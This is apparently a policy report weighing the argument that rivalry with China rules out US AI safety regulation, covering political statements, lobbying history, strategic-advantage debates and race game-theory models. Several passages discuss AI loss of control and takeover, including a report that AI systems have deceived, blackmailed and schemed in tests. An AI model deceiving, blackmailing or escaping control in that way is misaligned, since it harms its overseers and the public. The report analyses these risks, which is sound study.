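# Slowing a rival or racing ahead: the dilemma behind domestic AI safety regulation, and whether there is a middle path

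## The argument that a close rival leaves only two options

Opponents of AI safety regulation in the United States often argue that China is a close rival, meaning one near enough to overtake the United States in AI, and that this leaves only two options. They say either Washington can hold China back, chiefly by denying it advanced chips, or American companies can race ahead without safety rules that would slow them down. This report calls that the two-option argument. The contest is over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a few companies build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are trying to catch up.

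### The exchange of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He wanted pacing, which means deliberately moderating how fast AI capabilities advance without halting them. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly posted their agreement. The shift took nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), and came from companies that had been feuding for years. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported that some others in the industry disagreed.

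President Trump answered the next day that the United States leads China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," as quoted in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He allowed that some guardrails were possible, blamed the alarm on unnamed "negative forces," and suggested that winning would help with the risks. He had made a similar claim in July, saying of the AI race that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win" (Asia Times, 2026).

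Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was more explicit about policy. He told journalists on 15 September that there could be no moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", which he called a matter of national security for every American family (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further a few days before the executives spoke, saying at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that if Beijing came out on top, "there is no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In June he had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" America faced on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

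The executives' call had some scientific backing, as more than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement supporting a coordinated slowdown (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). But Garekar judged that neither major legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a serious incident (2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

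### The four premises

None of these officials laid out the reasoning in full. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Whoever leads in AI gains a decisive and lasting advantage.
2. The rival is close.
3. Safety rules at home cost enough speed to matter.
4. The rival will not slow down by itself, and no agreement can bind it.

Therefore a country must either slow the rival or race.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, falling behind would be ruinous and could really happen. If premise 3 is also true, each domestic safety rule makes that outcome more likely, and if premise 4 is true, nobody can count on China to adopt a matching one. The conclusion follows closely enough from the four premises that most replies deny one of them.

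Premise 1 has a mild and a strong form. In the mild form, put forward by the advisory firm American Global Strategies (2026), countries that fall behind will depend on foreign technology and be open to coercion. In the strong form, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to impose its will on all others, perhaps permanently. This advantage is usually expected to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable systems, so that no other country can catch up with the first to achieve it. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, describes and rejects this scenario in the council's podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*. He expects companies and armies to be slow to adopt any new model, however capable, and thinks the outcome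 of the race will depend on adoption.

Some of Trump's own advisers seem to agree with Mallaby. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan calling imminent human-level AI a distraction. For David Sacks, another adviser, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's," which is a claim about market share. If that is what winning means, spending a few months testing a model has a commercial cost, perhaps a large one, but it no longer follows that there is no day after tomorrow. An opponent of regulation who wants the urgency of the stronger sense of "wins" needs to defend that sense.

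How close the rival is depends on what one measures. A lead can be measured in months, as the time a follower takes to match the leader's best model. PolitiFact checked Trump's claim that the United States is far ahead. It cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who puts the delay at roughly six to 18 months, and Hassabis, who said in January 2026 that Chinese models were six months behind. In June, Mallaby put the delay at eight months. A lead can also be measured as a ratio of compute, the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. The gap is wide by that measure. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, US firms have roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 percent, a ratio of about seven to one.

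Premise 2 is therefore plausible if the lead is measured in months, but shaky if it is measured in compute. People who think the United States could slow down at home and still stay ahead reject premise 2, or at least deny that the lead is too small to give any of it up. Trump's boast about the size of the lead supports their position more than his own.

Johnson himself has said things that are hard to reconcile with premise 3. On the day he ruled out a moratorium, he also said the country needed independent auditors and transparency from developers. On 29 September, after a meeting of company heads at the White House, he announced a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", under which the companies promise internal controls and layers of internal and external review. (The administration now says "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems beyond human ability.)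 "Safety and innovation are not mutually exclusive pursuits," he said, in remarks that his office published as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). Anyone who believes that has given up premise 3 for at least some rules. A moratorium plainly slows development, but an audit may slow it very little, and the two-option argument doesn't apply to a rule with so little effect on speed. The argument has to be made separately for each regulation, based on how much that regulation slows development, but people often use it against regulation in general.

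The remaining claim, premise 4, is that China will neither slow down nor keep a bargain. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, denied this. He told television interviewers that people in China were looking at the same problems and that "mutual slowing" should be easy to arrange. "Easy" is surely too strong, but the administration has been willing to talk. On 16 September Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" with China at talks that weekend. By November Bessent was describing a standing dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), it contains no commitment to slow development. Premise 4 therefore survives in a narrower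 form. China will talk and may share test methods, but neither side has yet agreed to slow down.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is only that a government must slow the rival or race, which does not rule out safety rules. A government that slowed China enough could slow its own companies too without falling behind. To conclude that there should be no rules, an opponent of regulation must also argue that controls on China cannot slow it enough.

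The premises also don't address the dangers of the technology itself. Racing is the better option only if the harm that unregulated frontier AI might do is smaller than the harm of coming second. The main harm at issue in September was loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Trump responded that the critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". Coxon thought a race with China could be as dangerous as the race among American companies, and a reader who agrees can accept every numbered premise and still reject racing.

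People who make this argument also treat voluntary restraint oddly. Johnson said on 15 September that companies "can self-regulate" and that "if they want to slow it down, they should." Sacks similarly told the executives that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it. But China would gain as much time if the four leading American companies slowed down by choice as it would if Congress made them. Either Johnson and Sacks do not expect the companies to slow down, or they object more to government compulsion than to lost time. Objecting to compulsion would be a respectable position, but it would not depend on competition with China.

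### Controls on whom?

Some of the confusion arises because two people can both favour "slowing AI down through controls" and want opposite things. One may mean export controls on the rival, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or access to models to foreign buyers. The other may mean controls on their own country's laboratories, such as compulsory testing before release or a cap on the size of training runs. In the two-option argument, "slowing" means slowing China alone, whereas Amodei's September essay was about the pace of development everywhere, including at his own company.

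A country can decide whether to have safety rules at home separately from whether to put controls on its rival. That makes four combinations, and each has a supporter or something close to one.

| | Controls on the rival | No controls on the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules at home | Dario Amodei, Anthropic: independent auditors and slower development at home, tighter chip controls on China | Sebastian Mallaby, Council on Foreign Relations: compulsory federal testing before release, with some chip controls given up in a bargain with China |
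| No rules at home | Scott Bessent, US Treasury: win the race, and ban chip sales to a China-linked firm | Jensen Huang, Nvidia: no pile of new state rules, and sell American chips to the world |

Huang's position fits this argument most closely. As chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, he complained in November 2025 that American states might produce "50 new regulations" and warned that China was "going to win the AI race". Later that day he said it was vital that America win "by racing ahead", as Axios reported in *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Nvidia has also called export controls "misguided". Both views suit a company that sells chips, though that doesn't make either of them wrong.

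The other placements need more care. Mallaby wants a federal authority that would be legally required to test frontier models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines. He says he does not oppose chip controls in principle, but he would trade some of them away if that brought Beijing into a joint agreement. He therefore belongs in his cell only because controls are what he would give up first. Bessent fits his cell least well. He blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not banning exports of Nvidia chips to one China-linked firm, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* (2026), but a complaint about one firm does not amount to a general policy. He also serves an administration that planned to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, as Axios reported in *Race with China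 divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

Still, the table shows that the two choices are logically separate. Washington can restrict chip sales, inspect American laboratories, do both, or do neither. In practice the choices do affect each other. Controls that widen the American lead make rules at home easier to bear, which is roughly why Amodei wants both. Washington could also offer in a negotiation to sell China the chips it cannot now buy, which is why Mallaby would keep that offer available. Neither link forces a choice between slowing the rival and regulating at home, and the first is, if anything, a reason to do both.

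### Where the argument came from

American worry about losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies almost immediately began using this worry to seek public money and oppose restrictions. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, recounts that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned at a Senate hearing on the misuse of Facebook users' data that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

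US officials first used the argument to support slowing the rival. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a September 2022 speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that in fields such as advanced chips the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A month later the administration imposed sweeping controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. After ChatGPT appeared that November, Transformer reports, more people in policy circles came to believe the strong form of premise 1, that human-level AI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance.

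The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, by contrast, used the same premise to argue against AI safety regulation. In a 2023 essay, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" and argued for building as fast as possible. Sullivan did not draw that conclusion. An essay he co-wrote in 2026 treats managing AI's risks as a source of legitimacy and stability, not as a constraint, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research observatory. So a person can want the largest possible lead and still reject premise 3.

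From 2024, lobbyists regularly used the racing half of the argument. California's bill SB 1047 would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In 2025, the year before Altman endorsed a slower pace, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan. It brought China into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. That August, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies it says would "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

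Most of this record comes from Transformer, which has its own stake in the debate. It discloses that its main funder also paid for think tanks that helped shape the Biden export controls. The quotations are public and the pattern is clear, but the record doesn't establish how much the China argument changed. Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 without it. The fact that people with money at stake repeat the premises doesn't affect whether they are true, but it is a reason to ask for evidence for each one, which a lobbying campaign rarely supplies.

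The largest target was state law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. The House passed it as part of a budget bill, but the Senate struck it out in July by 99 votes to 1. By September Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort in the Senate, was arguing that beating China had to come before regulating AI safety because the winner's values would "dominate AI". The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements about the race, and its head said that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

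Trump revived the idea in November 2025, urging lawmakers to put it in the annual defence bill or pass it separately, and said that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America" if they did, Quartz reported. His later National AI Legislative Framework again asked Congress to override burdensome state laws and set one national standard instead of "fifty discordant ones". In May 2026 he called off the signing of an executive order on AI, again to keep the lead over China, according to The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep 'lead' over China* (2026).

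The demand for a single standard is partly a different argument. Companies might well spend more time complying with fifty sets of state rules than with one. That would support premise 3 as an objection to separate state rules, but not to a single federal rule of the same strictness.

In a 2026 Foreign Affairs article, Mallaby and Sebastian Elbaum describe what they call the AI trilemma: American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and these aims conflict. Safety rules are only a handicap in the two-option argument, but in the trilemma they also answer a demand from voters that a government cannot ignore for long. Mallaby also worries about a problem that the focus on beating China overlooks. If Chinese laboratories are eight months behind, or even 15, they will soon have models as good at hacking as Mythos, the Anthropic model that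 alarmed Washington in April 2026. If they continue their current practice, they will publish the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, and criminals will be able to run it without safeguards. Mallaby says the Trump administration officials he has met can explain at length how America will stay ahead of China but have "zero to say" about this problem.

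## Whether leading in AI is a matter of national survival

Premise 1, that whoever leads in AI gains a decisive and lasting advantage, is the reason to treat a commercial rivalry as an emergency. Countries fairly often lose technological leads and survive. If AI is different, it must be because of what the leader could do to everyone else. The politicians who invoke the race do not all fear the same loss.

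Some people who call leading in AI a matter of national survival fear military defeat. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system acts as its makers intend.) Others fear that authoritarian values would prevail. Vice President Vance has worried that if Americans paused for safety they might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The third fear is economic decline, which Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, listed first among the ways a country that lags in AI would fall behind. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote all three men as examples of one habit of thought, but the three fears would justify quite different responses.

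Only military defeat literally threatens a country's survival. A country can recover from economic decline, and governments routinely give up some growth for safer medicines, cars and chemicals. Some people also fear the spread of China's values, but whether that threatens survival depends on how it happens. Imposing them by conquest would be military defeat, but China could also spread them more slowly by exporting surveillance technology, which other countries can refuse to buy.

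### How a lead of months could become permanent

In the strong form of the argument that national survival depends on leading in AI, recursive self-improvement would turn a short lead into a large gap in capability, giving the leader military and economic dominance. That dominance would last because nobody could challenge it.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs at ten to a hundred times human speed. He reported that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be only a year or two from building its own successors unaided. After that, the country with the better models would use them to build the next ones faster than a rival with worse models could.

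*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, on how an AI race would differ from the Cold War. Brose said that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, America could have built missiles faster, but a country that falls behind on AI that keeps improving itself may find it "impossible" to ever catch up.

In June 2024, *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described how advanced AI could enable military conquest. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrated the effect of such a gap with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed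 that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could give as large an advantage, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly. He thought the leader might even be able to disarm a nuclear power by locating its submarines with better sensors, sabotaging its launchers with tiny drones, and building thousands of missile interceptors.

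AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both point out that AI could do those jobs instead. A ruler with obedient machines would have little to fear from a coup or a revolt, and if that ruler also dominated every other country, no outside power could end the regime.

Many specialists take parts of this argument seriously. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the survey and accepts that AI may bring enormous power, but argues that racing for it is a mistake.

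### Whether a short lead would grow

By Aschenbrenner's own figures, the value of a lead depends heavily on how much AI speeds up progress. If a century of progress took ten years, each year of lead would equal ten years of technology, so two or three years would equal the technological lead with which the coalition beat Iraq. At the same rate, the six to 18 months by which Sheehan thinks Chinese models trail American ones would equal five to 15 years. That would be a large advantage, but smaller than the coalition's, and Iraq, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if AI self-improvement ran much faster than that and the lead lasted throughout.

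In *Against racing to AGI*, an earlier paper by two of the same authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) ask how far ahead the winner of an AI race must be to dominate its rivals. Suppose AI advances through numbered levels of capability. A decisive strategic advantage may require a lead of many levels, say level 30 against level 15, whereas racers seem to assume that at some level a lead of one is enough. If many levels are needed, reaching a level first matters much less than staying far ahead, which is harder.

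A lead in AI is harder to keep because knowledge of the technology leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which does extra computation on a problem before answering. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but competitors could tell from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Followers can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with its models. They conclude that a leader who speeds up may speed up the follower too.

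A government can also steal a finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three.

Some technological leads last. Arbel and Tokson concede that the makers of stealth aircraft, and of the machines that print the most advanced chips, have stayed ahead for decades because their leads rest on factories, capital and skills that nobody can download. AI also depends on such things for its chips and power stations, and this may slow its self-improvement. Each advance may also be harder to find than the last. Nobody knows how much these constraints will slow progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that AI which keeps finding more efficient training methods might partly avoid them, and large leads could then open quickly.

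Premises 1 and 2 are in tension. Copying, distillation and theft keep China close to the United States, but they would also stop anyone, including China, from getting far ahead. A shortage of compute could let a leader pull far ahead, but the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Anyone who fears that China will pull far ahead has to believe that it will stay close by copying, and that its chip shortage will stop holding it back once self-improvement takes off.

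Aschenbrenner expected China to steal the algorithms, or the finished model, and then outbuild America in power supply. China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole United States has. His position is coherent, but his remedy was much tighter security at American laboratories, which would probably slow their researchers too.

### Whether capability becomes power

Even if one country opens a large lead in AI, it still has to turn that capability into power, and some scholars think this step is slow and decides the outcome. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, changed armed forces. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that any country will quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. An army's strength depends largely on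 how many of the important weapons it has, so a country with a brilliant drone design still has to build the drones in large numbers. Mallaby also expects companies and armies to be slow to adopt new models.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sets aside doubts about timing by assuming that AGI exists or is about to. Stokes still finds that building it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state with AGI would need to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and then use it for them. Stokes also advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which is sensible only if a country can come second and recover.

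If this school is right, a rule that delays a new model a few weeks for testing matters less than whether hospitals, firms and armies trust the model enough to use it. Arbel and Tokson therefore want the United States to lead by offering the most capable, safest and most reliable AI. But the same reasoning makes restrictions on how people may use AI look worse, because they would slow adoption directly. An opponent of regulation who cares about adoption should focus on opposing those.

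Some leads could still be dangerous under the adoption view. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies in which gaps in technology, deployment and hardware reinforce one another. Developers learn from wide use of AI how to improve it, and the earnings pay for more infrastructure. Because the real values are unknown, Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some simulations the follower copies, invests and catches up, while in others a modest early lead compounds into extreme dominance, with or without recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. A country might therefore lose badly by adopting AI slowly. A follower that acts early can often delay or avoid the leader's dominance when it comes from adoption and reinvestment, but has much less chance once an intelligence explosion,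 a rapid cycle of recursive self-improvement, is under way. Sytsma presents these results as conditional on avoiding loss of control of AI, which the model leaves out.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI markets work like this, though they admit there are strong arguments on both sides. Users switch easily between models, and AI products have few of the network effects that keep people on a social network because their friends use it. Either way, the economic version of premise 1 describes a possible and partly preventable loss, which a government can weigh against the harms of unsafe AI as usual.

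Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to the military version of the argument. Either China or America could answer an attempted conquest with a nuclear strike, however good the other's AI was. Amodei is "not totally sure" that deterrence would hold against an AI "country of geniuses". AI might find the submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches, or it might subdue a country through surveillance and propaganda, so gradually that there was no obvious moment to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if a superintelligence made them. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks and would be hard to disrupt by hacking. Nobody can settle this in advance. But a few surviving weapons would be enough to retaliate, so an attacker would have to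 find nearly every submarine and launcher at about the same time. The burden of proof therefore seems to lie with those who expect deterrence to fail.

### What the losing side would do

Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because an arms competition has no finish line. A lead in weapons is temporary unless its holder uses it to disable the competitor permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson argue that if officials mean that by winning, they should tell the public. If officials mean something else, they will have to defend the lead every year, and it is not clear what would count as victory.

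A rival that believed premise 1 would have reason to attack before another country gained a decisive advantage, as states have done in the past. War is the second of three dangers in Rendall and colleagues' paper. The others are that a rival overtakes the country that started the race and that humans lose control of the technology. It would be harder to judge who was ahead in AI than in missiles, which can be counted from the air, so governments might reach different conclusions. A race would also encourage armies to automate decisions that leaders now have time to think about, and it would raise tension over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

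They do not think a preventive war is likely. Officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither the United States nor China would lightly attack a nuclear power for running data centres. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and either country might accept such a risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself. This danger grows the more firmly both governments believe that coming second would be fatal.

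American leadership in AI would not by itself prevent the threat to values that Amodei describes. He warns that AI could entrench autocracy inside China even if no country could overpower the others. An American lead might protect other countries from Chinese domination. Amodei hopes a dominant coalition of democracies could also limit abuses inside autocracies, but that would take a much larger lead and a willingness to use it. He also worries about democratic governments turning AI on their own citizens. Rendall and colleagues argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States.

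### Whether the winner would be in control

The argument so far assumes that the winning country controls its AI, which Amodei's essay gives a reason to doubt. Before he considers what the Chinese government might do with a country of geniuses, he considers what the geniuses might do themselves, and judges that if they chose to, they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". He takes this risk seriously and notes that researchers have already seen AI systems deceive, blackmail and scheme in various settings, though he does not think theory shows a takeover to be inevitable or even probable.

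Premise 1 therefore supports caution as well as speed. An AI system that could outplan any army and break into any network would make losing to China ruinous, but the same abilities would make the system very hard to stop if it escaped its owner's control. Bauschard (2026), who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, asks in *The Race to What?* why anyone should assume that Washington would still control an AI powerful enough to overwhelm every other source of national strength.

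Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that an intelligence explosion could create a decisive strategic advantage while making it less likely that any government would hold it. An intelligence explosion is the most likely way to get a very large lead, but it also leaves people the least time to check what they are building.

Alignment would not remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five ways in which advanced AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm, and only a takeover by misaligned AI is mainly a technical problem. A tyrant could misuse obedient AI, or a frightened rival could start a war. Rapid disruptions could accumulate until institutions collapsed, or competition could push people to gradually hand over decisions to AI until they no longer governed themselves. Laws, treaties and public debate are part of the remedy for all of these, and faster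 AI models do not make legislatures work faster.

Advocates of racing might respond that a country could aim for AI strong enough to beat a rival but weak enough to control. Such AI may be possible. A model that finds software flaws faster than any human team could give an army a real advantage, and its operators could still switch it off. But a system that limited is unlikely to defeat a nuclear deterrent or secure permanent dominance. The stakes would then be closer to those of ordinary arms competition, and a safety rule that delayed development by a few weeks would no longer seem to threaten national survival.

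Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that governments might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. But a government that puts national survival first has no obvious reason to make that trade, because loss of control could mean extinction, which is at least as bad as defeat. The choice therefore depends on how likely each outcome is and how much racing changes those odds.

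### The case for arriving first

Racers reply that if somebody is going to build these systems, the most careful developer should get there first, with time to spare. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to give up part of its lead when the danger was greatest, for example by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to work on safety. A country two years ahead could do that, but with a lead of two months, he wrote, there would be "no margin at all for safety". Amodei gave ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, a similar reason for supporting export controls, saying that if the United States and China are nearly level, it will be rational for both to keep pushing. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it hoped democracies would have a commanding lead by 2028 and so avoid such a race.

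This is a good argument for having a lead, but also for using some of it to slow down, so it doesn't support the objection that safety rules use up the lead. Anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's reasoning should want some assurance that the leader will slow down when the time comes, which a company under commercial pressure cannot easily give by itself. Hegseth's view that imperfect alignment is the smaller risk suggests the government would keep going.

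The plan also assumes a lot. Rendall and colleagues point out that China would have to stand by while America approached decisive superiority, and that America would then have to intimidate or disarm China with tolerable losses. The American government would also have to care whether its superintelligence was aligned. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does, though the voluntary White House accord of 29 September is some evidence that it does.

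Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. They acknowledge the opposing view that alignment research needs better models, both to study and to use as assistants. But much of the field consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if the race keeps the developer from holding the model back.

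Whether a careful developer needs to hurry also depends on whether its rivals are racing. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously trying to reach superintelligence first. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's. If they are right, an American sprint could persuade China to start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who prefer cooperation and see deterrence as a possible but risky supplement, take no position on whether to race against an opponent who is certain to race regardless, and they think no real government fits that description. This leaves a gap in their case, because officials are seldom certain what a rival will do, and the likelihood of a race may frighten them enough to join it.

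### What chip policy assumes about superintelligence

Beliefs about premise 1 also affect what a government should do about its rival. In January 2026, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked in Foreign Affairs whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. They argued that if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing for it, Washington should tighten chip controls as far as it can enforce them.

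*If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, a February 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, applied the same reasoning but favored the opposite policy. It argued that delaying China's chips by a few years matters a great deal if America reaches superintelligence in those years and gains a permanent advantage. Otherwise, strict controls mostly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese chips, which are improving anyway. The commentary therefore supported Trump's December 2025 decision to license sales of Nvidia's H200, a capable chip but not the company's best.

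The conditional argument is sound, but later evidence counts against the factual claim behind it. The commentary held that improving models by adding data and compute seemed to have "hit a wall", and that future gains would come from useful applications. Two months later, the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in Washington. In August, CNAS described AI progress as steady. Amodei had already written in January that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. In October, Rendall and colleagues thought the work of coding agents inside AI companies was arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

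None of this proves that superintelligence is near. It is easier to train AI to write proofs and code than to run a war or an economy, because computers can check proofs and code. The doubts about adoption also remain. Supporters of looser controls can cite those doubts or argue that the controls don't work, but they can no longer credibly claim that AI has stalled.

The Trump administration has not settled on whether leading in AI is a matter of national survival. Selling H200 chips to China fits Sacks's view that winning means market share, but not Bessent's warning that there would be "no day after tomorrow". If superintelligence is close, advanced chips are among the last things the US should sell to a rival, and losing control of AI is also a near-term danger.

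## What models of a race say about safety

Whether it makes sense to race depends on how bad losing would be, how likely racing is to end in disaster, and how the rival would respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a way to combine these factors. A model can show what follows from a given belief about how dangerous AI is or what Beijing intends, including how much safety a lead of a given size allows, but it cannot show whether that belief is true.

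### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, introduced the model that most later ones build on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and equipment, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

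A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

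Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the strongest leads the second by an amount Δ (delta). The leader would like to be as safe as it can while still winning, but the second team can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

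s − Δ = (1 − e)s, or s = Δ/e.

In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. If the leader were any safer, the second team would take fewer precautions and win. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. The second team could win by cutting its safety to 0.2, but its payoff would then be 0.2, the same as the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by losing, so it gains nothing by doing this. If the lead were 0.15 and enmity stayed at 0.6, the risk of disaster would be 75 percent. If the lead stayed at 0.3, the risk would be 70 percent with an enmity of 1 and zero with an enmity of 0.3.

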